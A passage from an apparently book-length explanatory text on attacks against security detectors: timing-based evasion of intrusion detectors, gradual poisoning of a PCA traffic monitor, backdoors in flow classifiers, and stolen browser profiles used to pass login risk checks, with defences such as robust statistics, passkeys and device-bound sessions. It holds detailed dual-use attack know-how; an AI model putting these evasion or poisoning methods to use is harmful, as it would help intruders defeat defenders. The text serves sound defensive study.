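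Ennaji and colleagues tried the attack on 14 categories of malicious traffic from two industrial datasets, ToN-IoT and DataSense. The detectors were a random forest, a neural network and XGBoost, and they used five features based on packet counts, bytes and timing. The table shows the share of previously detected windows that escaped detection when the attacker could shift packets by up to one second.

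| Malicious traffic | Random forest | Neural network | XGBoost |
|---|---|---|---|
| DataSense, distributed denial of service | 87% | 96% | 85% |
| DataSense, denial of service | 79% | 91% | 81% |
| DataSense, reconnaissance | 6% | 61% | 7% |
| ToN-IoT, ransomware | 6% | 41% | 6% |
| ToN-IoT, backdoor | 22% | 23% | 17% |
| ToN-IoT, password guessing | 0.2% | 0.5% | 0.2% |
| ToN-IoT, distributed denial of service | 0% | 0.01% | 0% |

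The attack worked best on the two kinds of denial-of-service traffic in DataSense, which tie up a server with slow connections instead of flooding it. These flows last for many windows with few packets in each, so moving one packet can make a large difference. In ToN-IoT, the attack had almost no effect on scanning or on either kind of denial of service, as with password guessing. It moved packets between windows there too, but the features did not change enough to alter the verdict.

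The highest success rates are probably exaggerated. If the attack moves every packet out of a window, the detector has no record for that window, and the researchers count this as an evasion. But the packets are now in a neighbouring window, where the detector may still flag them. Ennaji and colleagues recognise the problem and say they measured success separately for windows that still contained packets, but they do not report those figures. For denial of service in DataSense, the random forest's overall accuracy was still 91% when 79% of detected windows were counted as evasions. Many empty windows would explain that, but so would a test set with few attacks.

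The paper also describes tests of an attacker who can delay packets but not send them early, and of one who wrongly guesses the length or starting point of the windows. It reports no results for either. The second test is important because an attacker who is wrong about the windows may shift packets without moving them across a window boundary. The researchers also changed timestamps in recorded traffic instead of sending packets over a live network, where the replies would have shifted too.

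Larger timing shifts are easier to notice. On the ToN-IoT backdoor traffic, four timing checks missed 84% of the altered traffic when shifts were limited to 0.1 seconds, but only 34% when the limit was one second. The most useful check compared the actual timing of packets with the expected timing. An attacker who wants the success rates in the table would therefore have a good chance of being discovered by a defender who looks for timing changes.

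For comparison, Ennaji and colleagues ran an attack that edited the features and queried the random forest after each change. It had a higher success rate than Phantom State on the backdoor traffic but needed 29,120 queries in total. Across seven categories in ToN-IoT, the number of queries ranged from 10 to 328,870, while Phantom State used none. But the highest number was for distributed denial of service, where Phantom State achieved nothing, so avoiding the queries was no advantage there. The query-based attack could also choose combinations of features that no real traffic would produce.

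Phantom State weakens the claim that evasion is impractical, because the attacker needs little knowledge and no feedback, and does not rely on gradients that daily retraining would make out of date. But it shares the main drawback of blind padding, which is that success depends on the traffic and the detector, and the attacker cannot tell whether the attack has worked.

### Choosing features that are hard to change

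All five features in the Phantom State experiment depend on the timing or volume of packets, which a sender can influence. A defender could rely more on features that a sender cannot easily change. elShehaby and Matrawy (2024), in *A Novel Perturb-ability Score*, proposed a way to find them. They give each feature five ratings between 0 and 1 and combine them:

> score = (*p*₁ · *p*₂ · *p*₃ · *p*₄ · *p*₅)^(1/5)

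A score of 0 means that an attacker cannot change the feature without breaking the attack or the connection, and a score of 1 means that the feature is easy to change. The first rating is 0 for features such as addresses and port numbers. The second is lower for features with few possible values. The third is 0.5 + 0.5/2*ᶜ*, where *c* is the number of other features linked to this one. The fourth is 0 if the attacker cannot control the feature, as with replies that the sender cannot influence. The fifth is 0.5 for features that depend on the whole flow, such as averages.

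Suppose the longest gap between sent packets is linked to two other features. Its third rating is 0.5 + 0.5/4 = 0.625 and the others are 1, so its score is about 0.91. The average size of the sent packets has the same number of links, but its fifth rating is 0.5, so it scores about 0.79. The average size of the server's replies scores 0 if nothing the attacker sends affects it, because the ratings are multiplied and a single 0 makes the whole score 0.

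elShehaby and Matrawy class a feature as easy to change if it scores at least 0.87, and as hard to change if it scores 0. They applied this to UNSW-NB15 and a corrected version of CSE-CIC-IDS2018.

| Dataset | Hard to change | In between | Easy to change |
|---|---|---|---|
| UNSW-NB15 (47 features) | 25 (53%) | 4 (9%) | 18 (38%) |
| CSE-CIC-IDS2018, corrected (88 features) | 38 (43%) | 19 (22%) | 31 (35%) |

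A defender can drop the easily changed features and retrain the detector. If retraining is impractical, the defender can replace those features with a fixed neutral value, such as the average from the training data. An attacker can still change the traffic, but changes to those features no longer affect the detector. elShehaby and Matrawy report that both methods made evasion much harder while detection remained good. Unlike adversarial training, neither requires the defender to predict the attack.

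A detector that uses only hard-to-change features loses information. Some of those features, such as addresses and ports, may also be less useful on another network because they can reflect how a laboratory set up its recording. elShehaby and Matrawy tried to reduce this problem by using the region of the destination address instead of the address itself.

That choice exposes a weakness in the scores, which treat the destination and its replies as largely beyond the attacker's control. This is reasonable when the attack targets somebody else's server, but malware often reports to a server that the attacker runs. The attacker can then decide how that server replies, which port it uses and which country it is in, much as the impostor in the login example chose a connection from the owner's country. To catch this kind of malware, a defender would have to rescore the features on the assumption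 that the attacker controls both ends, and far fewer of them would be hard to change.

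## Teaching a traffic monitor to accept an attack

Retraining can stop an evasion attack from working, but the detector then learns from traffic an attacker may have sent. *ANTIDOTE* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2009) showed how an attacker could use this to hide a flood of traffic from a monitor on a large network. The attacker sends extra traffic for a week or more, the monitor learns to treat it as normal, and the later flood no longer stands out.

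### How the monitor defines normal

The monitor watches a backbone network, which carries traffic between cities. It is meant to detect denial-of-service attacks, in which someone sends a victim so much traffic that the victim cannot serve anyone else. Even a large flood can be hard to see on a single busy link, so the monitor analyzes all the links together.

Rubinstein and colleagues used traffic recorded in 2004 on Abilene, a US backbone network with 12 sites. Every five minutes, the monitor receives the volume of traffic on each of 54 links. These volumes tend to rise and fall together, partly because traffic between two sites usually crosses several links. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions in which such data vary most. On Abilene, four directions, which together form the "normal subspace", captured most of the variation in the 54 volumes.

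The monitor splits each new measurement into a part that lies inside this subspace and a part that lies outside it. It raises an alarm if the outside part is too large:

> ‖*P*(*x* − *c*)‖² > *Q*

Here *x* is the list of link volumes, *c* is their average during training, *P* keeps only the part outside the normal subspace, and *Q* is the threshold.

Suppose the network has only two links, A and B, which normally carry equal traffic. An attacker who plans to flood link B adds traffic to it for a week, adding more in busy periods than in average ones.

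| Period | Link A | Link B, normally | Link B, with extra traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Average | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| Busy | 6 | 6 | 10 |

On a graph with link A on the horizontal axis and link B on the vertical axis, the normal measurements lie on the line B = A. A flood that adds 10 units to link B in an average period moves the measurement from (4, 4) to (4, 14). The squared distance from the new point to the line is 50, so a monitor with a threshold of 25 for that squared distance raises an alarm.

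The measurements with extra traffic lie on a steeper line. None has a squared distance of more than 8 from the old line, so the monitor accepts them all and learns the steeper line at the end of the week. The attacker then stops adding traffic and sends the flood. The measurement is still (4, 14), but its squared distance from the new line is only 12.8, and the monitor accepts it.

### One week of extra traffic

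In the study, the attacker controls computers or a router at one site where traffic enters the network. The attacker can add traffic but cannot delay or remove other people's traffic or falsify the volumes reported to the monitor. The operator retrains the monitor every week on the previous week's traffic, leaving out any intervals the monitor flagged.

Rubinstein and colleagues compared attackers with different amounts of knowledge. The least informed adds a fixed amount of traffic at random times. A locally informed attacker sees the current volume on the entry link and adds traffic only when that volume is above average, adding more the higher it is. This increases the variation that PCA measures. A globally informed attacker knows the traffic on every link, including future traffic. Nobody could know that, but this case suggests how much damage this kind of poisoning could do.

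The researchers trained the monitor on one week of data and simulated a flood in every five-minute interval of the next week, on each of the network's 144 flows between sites. The clean monitor missed 3.67% of these floods. When the locally informed attacker's extra traffic raised the average volume on the affected links by 10%, the monitor missed 28%. It missed 38% when the globally informed attacker caused the same increase, and more than 90% when that attacker raised the volume by about 30%.

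Changing the threshold did not solve the problem, because with 20% extra traffic from the locally informed attacker, the monitor was on average little better than guessing at any threshold. Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2008) had found in *Evading Anomaly Detection through Variance Injection Attacks on PCA* that including more directions in the normal subspace did not help either.

The 3.67% figure makes the clean monitor look better than it usually was, because the researchers chose the two weeks in which it missed the fewest floods. They also made every flood the same size, regardless of how much traffic the flow normally carried. The rates are more useful for comparing clean and poisoned monitors than for predicting how many floods would get through on another network.

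### Raising the traffic a little each week

A sudden 10% or 20% increase in traffic may attract attention, so Rubinstein and colleagues tested a slower attack, which they called "Boiling Frog" after the folk tale about a frog in slowly heated water. The attacker begins with a little extra traffic and increases it every week. Each retrained monitor accepts slightly more than the last, so most of the next week's extra traffic also enters the training data.

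When traffic on the affected links grew by 5% a week, the monitor missed 50% of floods after three weeks. At 15% a week, it missed more than 70%. Removing flagged intervals before retraining gave little protection. On the slower schedules, the monitor rejected only about 5% of the extra traffic. On the 15% schedule, it rejected more at first, but the rate had dropped to about 5% after about a month.

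In the one-week attack, the attacker needed about 18% extra traffic to make the monitor miss half the floods. Growth of 5% a week compounds to about 16% after three weeks, so the slow attack ends up adding almost as much traffic. Its advantage is that it avoids a sudden jump.

The researchers tested the slow attack on simulated traffic with a stable weekly pattern. Real Abilene traffic changed so much over the six months that PCA often performed badly even without an attacker. They argued that a monitor that fails on stable traffic is unlikely to do better on changing traffic. That seems reasonable, but an operator might not have relied on this monitor for months.

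### A monitor based on medians

The attack works because PCA finds directions with high variance, and a few extreme measurements can increase variance greatly. The researchers' alternative, also called ANTIDOTE, measures spread by the median absolute deviation, which is the median distance of the data points from their median.

For the numbers 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, the median is 3 and the distances from it are 2, 1, 0, 1 and 2, so the median absolute deviation is 1. If the 5 becomes 100, the standard deviation rises from 1.6 to about 44, but the median absolute deviation is still 1. An attacker would have to control half of the data to move the median absolute deviation arbitrarily far. ANTIDOTE looks for the directions in which this measure is largest, and also uses medians to set its alarm threshold.

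In *Behavior of Machine Learning Algorithms in Adversarial Environments*, Nelson (2010) reports that ANTIDOTE performed almost as well as the original monitor on clean data and missed about half as many floods after a week of poisoning by the locally informed attacker. It also did better against the slow attack. With traffic growing by 2% a week, ANTIDOTE missed fewer than 20% of floods after ten weeks, while the original monitor missed more than half. When traffic grew by 5% or 15% a week, ANTIDOTE's miss rate peaked after a few weeks and then fell, because the extra traffic had become unusual enough for it to reject.

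These tests used attacks designed for ordinary PCA. The globally informed attack did the most damage to the original monitor but the least to ANTIDOTE, presumably because the researchers had optimised it for PCA. Adding fixed amounts at random times remained as effective as before. Nelson leaves open what the worst attack on ANTIDOTE would be, so the results show that medians help against these attacks, but not how much damage a better one could do.

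### The arithmetic of gradual poisoning

For a simpler detector, we can calculate how much data an attacker needs. Suppose the detector stores the average of *n* normal points and accepts any new point within a distance *r* of that average. To make it accept a point that lies *D* beyond this limit, the attacker has to move the average by *D* toward that point.

The best poisoned point lies exactly *r* from the current centre, in the direction of the target. The detector just accepts it, and no other acceptable point moves the centre further. If the detector keeps all its data, the first poisoned point moves the centre by *r*/(*n* + 1), the next by *r*/(*n* + 2), and so on. After *m* points, the total movement is

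> *r* · [1/(*n* + 1) + 1/(*n* + 2) + … + 1/(*n* + *m*)] ≈ *r* · ln(1 + *m*/*n*).

Setting this equal to *D* gives *m* ≈ *n*(e^(*D*/*r*) − 1). The number of points grows exponentially with the distance because each new point has less influence than the one before.

A detector that has to follow changing traffic may instead keep *n* fixed and drop an old point whenever it adds a new one. If the dropped point lies at the current centre, each poisoned point moves the centre by *r*/*n*, so the attacker needs *m* = *nD*/*r* poisoned points. The table gives approximate results for *n* = 1,000.

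| Distance to move the centre | Poisoned points, all data kept | Poisoned points, old data replaced |
|---|---|---|
| *r* | 1,700 | 1,000 |
| 2*r* | 6,400 | 2,000 |
| 5*r* | 147,000 | 5,000 |

Blaine Nelson and Anthony Joseph published the exponential result in 2006. Nelson had helped build a detector for email viruses, and later realised the team had never considered that its training data might be contaminated. Kloft and Laskov (2010), in *Online Anomaly Detection under Adversarial Impact*, gave another proof and added the result for replaced data. Dropping a random old point gives the same result on average. Dropping the old point nearest to the new one slows the attacker if there are few features, but the number of points needed still grows only in proportion to the distance.

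Both formulas assume that every new point comes from the attacker. If only a share *ν* does, genuine points keep pulling the centre back toward its original position. When the centre has moved by *D*, an attack point pulls it outward by *r*/*n*, and a genuine point pulls it back by *D*/*n* on average. The two balance when *νr* = (1 − *ν*)*D*, so the centre can move on average by at most

> *D* = *r* · *ν*/(1 − *ν*).

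To move it by 2*r*, the attacker would have to supply at least two-thirds of the new data, however long the attack lasted.

However, real attacks may start much closer to the limit. Kloft and Laskov tested 20 kinds of attack on a detector trained on requests to a real web server. The attacks lay only 0.06*r* to 0.18*r* outside the accepted region, and an attacker who controlled 5% to 15% of the traffic could get them accepted. For one attack, the formula gave a minimum share of 15.2%, and in simulation the attack succeeded with 16% and failed with 14%. Even 5% may be hard to reach unnoticed on a very busy site, but on a small one it could be a few dozen requests a day.

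### The retraining dilemma

Daily retraining undermined the evasion attacks in elShehaby and Matrawy's experiment, but poisoning attacks depend on retraining. Huang, Joseph and colleagues (2011) point out that an attacker can make a weak attack much stronger by coordinating it over many rounds of retraining.

Nelson's analysis also shows how the frequency of retraining matters. Take the detector that keeps all its data, and suppose the operator retrains it *T* times during the attack instead of after every point. The number of poisoned points needed is then at least

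> *n* · [(1 − *D*/(*rT*))^(−*T*) − 1].

With *n* = 1,000 and *D* = 2*r*, the attacker needs 15,000 poisoned points over four rounds of retraining and about 8,300 over ten. The number approaches 6,400 as retraining becomes continuous. One round cannot move the centre by more than *r*, because every poisoned point has to be within *r* of the old centre. Retraining less often therefore forces the attacker to use more poisoned points, but it also gives an evasion attack more time to work.

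Keeping old data involves a similar trade-off. If an attacker needs 6,400 poisoned points to move the centre by 2*r*, a genuine change in traffic will take at least as many. Until then, the detector may flag normal activity. This is why Nelson considered the exponential result less useful than it first appears.

Checking each new model against the previous one does not fully solve the problem, because the slow attack keeps each step small. Comparing the new model with an older one trained on trusted data would reveal the accumulated change, but also every legitimate change since then, and someone would have to tell the two apart. Limiting how much training data comes from any one source would help if the attacker controls only a few sources.

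### Poisoning experiments from 2026

Some recent attacks leave a detector's ordinary performance almost unchanged. In *Analyzing and Mitigating Poisoning Attacks on Flow-Based Intrusion Detection*, Spelter, Loevenich and colleagues (2026) planted backdoors in a neural network trained on CSE-CIC-IDS2018. A backdoor is a hidden rule that makes a detector accept an attack when a particular trigger is present, such as an unusual value of one feature. Altering 0.001% of the training data, or ten flows in every million, was enough to plant one. Timing features made the most effective triggers, while packets-per-second features generally needed more poisoned data.

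This is a feature-space result on a dataset with known faults, and the model may have had some of the weakness before it was poisoned. Spelter and colleagues ranked features by how small a change would get most attacks accepted, and in one poisoned model the trigger feature came only 21st. To find the trigger, they had to compare the model with a second one trained on a small set of trusted data. The trigger feature then came first in two of the cases they describe and second in another. An operator without trusted data could not make this comparison.

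Some detectors learn continually and replay stored examples at each update so that they do not forget earlier attacks. *Adaptive Intrusion Detection System using Transformer-Based Neural Networks and Continual Learning Approach* (2026) points out that a corrupted stored example can affect every later update. *Theory of Continual Learning Against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2026) proves that a system can still learn correctly by checking each new task against the last one, provided that poisoned tasks become rare relative to the total. The slow attack on the backbone monitor poisons every week's data, so this guarantee may offer little help while the attack lasts.

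In a federated detector, several organisations train models on their own traffic and send only the models or updates to a central server, which combines them. This keeps the traffic private but creates another weak point, because the server cannot inspect the data behind each contribution. In *BRFID* (2026), one of three participants reversed labels in its training data. The shared model's accuracy stayed stable (it was 99.96% without an attack), but the accuracy of the attacker's own model fell sharply, which revealed the attacker.

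However, reversing labels is a crude attack. A backdoor like the one Spelter and colleagues planted would leave the attacker's model accurate on ordinary traffic, so an accuracy check would probably miss it. *SecureDyn-FL* (2026) reports that its defence for federated detectors withstood a range of simulated attacks, even when participants had different kinds of traffic. Such differences can make attackers harder to identify, because an honest participant with unusual traffic can look like one.

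All these attacks were experiments, and none of the studies documents a poisoned intrusion detector in real use. The closest evidence concerns spam filters. Huang and colleagues wrote in 2011 that known attacks on deployed filters were mostly evasion. But Nelson reproduces four real emails that contain no sales pitch, three of them full of rare words, and calls them "suspiciously similar" to poisoning. A filter trained on such messages would probably treat those words as signs of spam. The resemblance does not prove that anyone intended this. Successful poisoning of a traffic monitor would be even harder to recognise afterwards, because the operator would find only an attack that raised no alarm and some accepted traffic in the training data.

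## Stolen browser profiles and login risk checks

An impostor with a stolen password can sometimes also buy the data that make a login look like the owner's. Criminal markets have sold passwords along with details of the victim's browser and software that reproduces those details on the buyer's computer. Buyers use these to try to get past risk-based authentication, a check that many online services run after someone enters the correct password.

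In a login risk check, the service compares the new login's device, browser, location, time and sometimes typing behaviour with the account's history, as Wiefling, Jørgensen and colleagues (2022) explain in *Pump Up Password Security!* If everything looks familiar, it admits the user. If something has changed, it may ask for further proof, such as a code sent by email, and it may block a login that looks very unusual. Services do this partly because few people turn on two-factor authentication, which always requires a second proof of identity besides the password. In 2021, about 4% of Facebook users had turned it on.

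### Scoring a login

The imaginary webmail company added fixed points for a new device or country. In *Who Are You?*, Freeman, Jain and colleagues (2016) derived a score from probabilities instead and tested it on logins to LinkedIn, in what they describe as the first public evaluation of such a system. The score starts from a likelihood ratio, which measures how much better an attack would explain the login than a genuine visit would:

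> *p*(*x*, *u* | attack) / *p*(*x*, *u* | genuine)

Here *x* is the list of features and *u* is the account. A service can't estimate this ratio directly, because it may never have seen this exact combination of features. Freeman and colleagues therefore assume that the features are independent of one another, and that attackers choose theirs without regard to whose account they are attacking. If the service also has no data on which addresses or browsers attackers prefer, the score becomes

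> score = [∏ₖ *p*(*xₖ*) / *p*(*xₖ* | *u*, genuine)] · *p*(*u* | attack) / *p*(*u* | genuine).

Each factor in the product except the last divides a value's share of all logins by its share of this user's logins. The last factor compares how often attackers target the account with how often its owner logs in.

Suppose there are two features, country and browser, and the last factor is 1. The service admits logins that score below 0.5, blocks those above 50 and challenges the rest.

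| Login | Country | Browser | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owner at home | 0.45/0.9 = 0.5 | 0.09/0.9 = 0.1 | 0.05 | Admit |
| Owner abroad | 0.01/0.001 = 10 | 0.09/0.9 = 0.1 | 1 | Challenge |
| Impostor abroad | 0.01/0.001 = 10 | 0.2/0.02 = 10 | 100 | Block |
| Impostor who copies the country | 0.45/0.9 = 0.5 | 0.2/0.02 = 10 | 5 | Challenge |
| Impostor who copies both | 0.45/0.9 = 0.5 | 0.09/0.9 = 0.1 | 0.05 | Admit |

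The owner has never logged in from abroad, but a probability of zero would make the score undefined, so the service reserves a small probability, here 0.001, for values it has not seen. Freeman and colleagues give more of this probability to a new network address from a familiar internet provider than to one from an unfamiliar country.

An impostor who copies both features gets exactly the owner's risk score, and that score is even lower if the owner's browser is rare. If the browser accounted for 0.1% of all logins instead of 9%, a match would multiply the score by about 0.001 instead of 0.1. This weighting is reasonable if attackers choose their browsers without regard to the victim, but the buyer of a stolen profile deliberately copies the victim's browser.

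### What copying does to detection

Freeman and colleagues used six months of LinkedIn logins as history and tested the score on logins from the next six months, including about 300,000 genuine ones. Their best version used only the network address, the browser's description of itself, and the reputation of each, which measures how often that address or browser had been involved in abuse. They simulated four attackers who all knew the password and set the threshold so that 10% of genuine logins would trigger a challenge.

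| What the attacker does | Attacks detected | Attacks detected without reputation data |
|---|---|---|
| Runs a simple script from a hosting company | about 100% | 99% |
| Varies addresses and browsers at random | 99% | 97% |
| Copies the victim's country | 99% | 80% |
| Copies the victim's country and browser | 74% | 19% |

A system that challenged 10% of logins at random would catch 10% of attacks, so a detection rate of 19% is not much use. Even the 74% may be too high, because the researchers picked the attacker's addresses in proportion to how risky LinkedIn already considered them, whereas a careful attacker would look for an address with a clean record.

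A false positive rate of 10% is more tolerable at a login page than in intrusion detection, because the user can resolve each false alarm by entering a code. But people get tired of these challenges. Wiefling and colleagues studied this trade-off using a year of data on 3.3 million customers of the Norwegian company Telenor, whose security team had found 87 real account takeovers. The score could detect 68 of them, or 78%, while challenging a typical user with 12 previous logins about once every six logins. To detect 72, it would have to challenge that user at more than half of their logins.

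Those 87 cases do not include takeovers that nobody noticed, in which the logins may have looked more like the owner's. But 97% of the attacks the researchers identified came from outside the victim's country. Most attackers evidently made little effort to blend in, so a login check that stops them is worth having even if it fails against a good imitation of the owner.

### A market for copied identities

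In *Impersonation-as-a-Service* (2020), Michele Campobasso and Luca Allodi studied an invitation-only Russian market, which they did not name, that made good copies of browser profiles easy to get. The market relied on malware that collected saved passwords and cookies from infected computers. Cookies are small files that websites store in a browser to recognise it later. The malware also collected the details that make up a browser fingerprint, such as the browser version, screen size and installed fonts, which together may identify one device among millions.

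The market offered each victim's data as a profile. Buyers could search by country or by the websites whose passwords a profile included. According to the market, it updated profiles when victims' data changed and removed each one after selling it. Buyers also received browser software that loaded the profile and could send their traffic through a connection near the victim.

Logging in with a stolen browser profile is a mimicry attack that requires almost no knowledge of the detector. The attackers who evaded the intrusion detectors pH and PAYL had to work out what those detectors had learned, but someone who buys a profile can present the victim's own data. Freeman and colleagues point out that an attacker who can copy every feature gains nothing by learning how the detector combines them.

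The market listed about 262,000 profiles from 213 countries and territories in early 2020. Prices ranged from $0.70 to $96, and half the profiles cost $5 or less. In a statistical model of the prices, access to a cryptocurrency service added about $10 and access to a payment service about $6. A fingerprint taken directly from the victim's device added only about $1, so buyers seem to have paid mainly for what they could steal. Just 4.3% of profiles included such a fingerprint, and for the others the market offered to generate one from the rest of the stolen data.

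For ethical reasons, Campobasso and Allodi bought no profiles, so they could not check whether the copies worked. The market watched for automated visitors and banned five of the eleven accounts they used to read its listings. They avoided further bans by making their software behave more like a person, with breaks and with pauses that depended on the length of each page, which was in effect a mimicry attack on the market's detector.

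Three years later, they measured the market's sales over 161 days in *Know Your Cybercriminal* (2023). In that period, the market sold up to about 700 profiles a day and took in an estimated $540,000 to $715,000. A profile's chance of selling fell sharply after its first day listed and was negligible after the sixth. Buyers may have worried that older passwords and cookies would no longer work, but the sales data cannot confirm this.

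### The action against Genesis Market

On 4 April 2023, police shut down Genesis Market, which sold the same kind of product. The FBI and the Dutch police led the operation, which involved 17 countries. Europol's *Takedown of notorious hacker marketplace selling your identity to criminals* (2023) reports that it led to 119 arrests and 208 searches. Buyers received a browser that imitated the victim's, so that a website would not detect a change of location, browser fingerprint or operating system. They also received an alert when a victim changed a password.

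Genesis may have been the market that Campobasso and Allodi studied. Both required an invitation, had a lowest price of $0.70 and supplied software to imitate a victim's browser. But the researchers say the market they studied had operated since late 2016, and the U.S. Department of Justice's *Criminal Marketplace Disrupted in International Cyber Operation* dates Genesis to March 2018.

Official figures for the size of Genesis also differ. Europol counted more than 1.5 million listings and 2 million identities at the time of the takedown. The Department of Justice said that Genesis had offered data from more than 1.5 million computers since it opened, including 80 million sets of login details. But Eurojust's *Online market selling stolen account credentials to criminals worldwide taken down* (2023) gives a figure of about 460,000 devices with data on sale at the end. The larger figures are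 probably totals over five years. None of the three statements includes the number of accounts that buyers got into, or how often they succeeded because of a copied browser.

The trade in stolen data has continued. *Tracking What Works* (2026) analyses 53,896 sets of data that credential-stealing malware took from victims' computers. A monitoring company observed these sets between June and August 2025. They include browsing histories and details of the computers.

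### Copied fingerprints on real websites

In *Phish in Sheep's Clothing*, Lin, Ilia and colleagues (2022) examined 300 popular websites that ran fingerprinting code and supported two-factor authentication. Only 16 used fingerprints to recognise a returning device, while the rest relied on cookies. Financial services were overrepresented among the 16, which included two of the four banks in the sample and four of the eight tax-preparation services.

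The researchers logged in to their own accounts on one laptop, which stood in for the victim's. On that laptop, they then visited their own page, which collected its fingerprint the same way the target website did. They then entered the correct password on a second laptop, which had a different browser and operating system but was altered to report the first laptop's fingerprint. Fourteen of the 16 websites normally required a second factor from a new device, but nine of those 14 (64%) did not require one from the altered laptop.

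Whether the attack worked depended on how the website checked the network address:

| Address check | Websites | Skipped the second factor |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 5 |
| Relied on information the sender could falsify | 3 | 3 |
| Accepted any address in the victim's city | 1 | 1 |
| Required an address the victim had used before | 5 | 0 |

One of the two remaining websites responded to a login from a new device only by emailing the owner, and the copied fingerprint stopped that email. The researchers count this as a success, which brings the total to ten out of 16. They used the other website to test stolen cookies.

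The researchers selected the websites most likely to be vulnerable, so these shares do not describe websites in general. The result is still serious for the services concerned, because asking for a second factor at every login would have stopped the impostor. The websites that relied on the fingerprint instead gave up that protection to spare their users some trouble.

Lin and colleagues reported the problem to every vulnerable website, and six companies had replied by the time the paper came out. One bank confirmed the attack and started work on a fix, and an online shop said it already knew about the problem. A trading service later made two-factor authentication the default, but only for new accounts. A tax service stopped using fingerprints and went back to cookies. The researchers could not tell whether either change was a response to their report.

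The researchers also looked for signs that criminals were doing this. Phishing pages, which imitate a real website to collect passwords, often record some browser characteristics, but usually not everything a copy requires. The vulnerable bank was an exception. In data from May 2020 to April 2021, 74 of the 330 analysable pages imitating it collected enough to skip its second factor. In the oldest data, from 2018 and 2019, only one in 83 did.

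### Typing and other behaviour

A service can also measure behaviour, such as typing rhythm or mouse movements. Behaviour seems harder to copy than a list of fonts, because a phishing page captures only a short sample of it. Malware that stays on a computer can record much more, and the market that Campobasso and Allodi studied advertised cookies that carried information about the victim's behaviour.

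The simplest test of a behavioural detector, called a "zero-effort" test, checks whether it rejects other people typing as they normally do. A statistical attack instead generates input from data on how people generally behave. Such attacks had already defeated several kinds of biometric login when Stanciu, Spolaor and colleagues (2016) wrote *On the Effectiveness of Sensor-enhanced Keystroke Dynamics Against Statistical Attacks*, which studies them on a phone system that combines typing rhythm with sensor readings. An attacker with recordings of a particular victim would be even more dangerous.

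Even a feature that is hard to copy helps only if it differs between genuine logins and attacks. Freeman and colleagues considered using the time between a person's logins, which an attacker cannot learn from a single visit to a phishing page. But in a rough check of LinkedIn's data, these times looked very similar for genuine logins and attacks, so the feature would have helped little.

### Stolen sessions and borrowed home addresses

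An impostor may not have to log in. After a user logs in, a website usually gives the browser a session cookie so that the user does not have to enter the password on every page. Malware can copy this cookie and send it to an attacker, who can then use the account without a password, as Help Net Security's *To counter cookie theft, Chrome ships device-bound session credentials* (2026) explains. Two-factor authentication does not prevent this, because the owner has already completed it.

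A website could repeat its risk check while the session is open, but few seem to do so. Lin and colleagues cite an earlier study of cookie theft in which only one website's checks kept the attackers out. Lin's team tested a website that made such checks and found that, even with a copied browser, a stolen cookie worked only from a network address the victim had used before. The company later removed the checks, and the cookie then worked from any device or address.

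Checks on the network address have become less reliable too. A residential proxy network sends a customer's traffic through other people's home internet connections, so it appears to come from an ordinary household. Some of those households do not know that their devices are part of the network. In January 2026 Google took legal action to seize the domains used to control devices in IPIDEA, one of the largest such networks, as Reuters' *Google disrupts large residential proxy network* (2026) reported. In one week that month, Google saw more than 550 threat groups use IPIDEA's addresses, according to Help Net Security's *Google disrupts proxy network used by 550+ threat groups*. In July Google and the FBI acted against another network, NetNut, a step the Google Threat Intelligence Group (2026) described as a continuation of the same effort.

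Such a network weakens reputation data, the best remaining defence in the LinkedIn experiment. An attacker who copies the victim's country and browser and uses a clean home address might face a detection rate closer to the 19% measured without reputation data. The address may also belong to the victim's own internet provider, which makes it look more familiar. A busy proxy address can acquire a bad reputation over time, but a service that blocks it also blocks the people who live there.

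Requiring an IP address that the owner has used before would still stop most of these logins, but it would also block many genuine users who are travelling or whose provider has assigned them a new address. Wiefling and colleagues suggest roughly estimating the user's distance from the time a message takes to reach them and return. To match the expected time, an attacker would need a device in the victim's area. Proxy networks rent out such devices, but relaying the traffic to a distant attacker adds a delay that might reveal the attack.

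### Proof instead of resemblance

All these checks test whether a login resembles earlier ones. A service can instead use cryptography to require proof that the user holds a particular secret key. An impostor cannot produce this proof by copying the appearance of the owner's browser.

A passkey replaces the password with a pair of cryptographic keys. The website stores the public key, and the owner's device keeps the private key. At each login, the website sends a new random number, the device signs it with the private key, and the website checks the signature with the public key. An attacker who records the signature cannot reuse it, because the next number will be different. The browser also ties each passkey to the website's address, so a phishing page at another address cannot obtain a valid signature. Some systems synchronise private keys between the owner's devices, which makes it easier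 to replace a lost phone, but the account used for synchronisation then needs strong protection too.

Many services that support passkeys still let people log in with a password or recover an account by email. An impostor can use either route to avoid the passkey, and the risk check then matters as much as before. A passkey also protects only the login, so malware can still steal the session cookie that the website issues afterwards.

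Device-bound sessions address the second gap. At login, the browser creates a pair of keys and stores the private one in the computer's security hardware. The website issues short-lived cookies and renews them only if the browser proves it still has the private key, so a cookie copied to another computer soon stops working. According to Feisty Duck's *Google Debuts Device-Bound Session Credentials Against Session Hijacking*, people at Google had tried to design something similar for more than a decade. *Protecting Cookies with Device Bound Session Credentials* (Ackerman, Rubery and Ehinger, 2026) announced the current version's release to Chrome users on Windows in April 2026 and a planned Mac version. By the end of May, it was on by default for users of Google's workplace services in Chrome on Windows.

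Google's *Prevent account takeovers with Device Bound Session Credentials (DBSC)* (2026) says only that the system reduces the risk of session theft. Malware that stays on the victim's computer can still use the account from there, with the real browser, address and key, without taking the cookie anywhere. Other websites also have to add support for DBSC before it protects their users.

Services can limit the damage when a login check mistakenly accepts an impostor. *Adaptive Authorization as a Second Line of Defense* (2026) proposes restricting what a session may do based on the remaining risk that the wrong person has logged in, how critical each operation is and how much the restriction would inconvenience a genuine user. An email service might let a doubtful session read messages but require fresh proof of identity before changing the recovery address. That would keep an impostor from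 locking the owner out, but the impostor could still read the mail.

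## Face recognition at the point of entry

When someone opens a bank account or registers a company online, the service may have no account history for login checks to use and no passkey that it knows belongs to that person. Many services therefore ask the applicant to look into a phone camera, and software compares the face with an official photo. Phones and office doors use similar software, which compares the face with a picture the user supplied earlier.

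### From a face to a verdict

Face recognition software does two jobs. Verification checks whether a face belongs to one claimed person, such as the owner of a phone. Identification searches a set of known people for a match, as a stadium might do to spot banned fans. Suppose the software wrongly matches two strangers once in 10,000 comparisons. An impostor who claims to be one person has a 0.01% chance of passing by luck, but a search through 1,000 people has about a 9.5% chance of matching a stranger to someone in the set.

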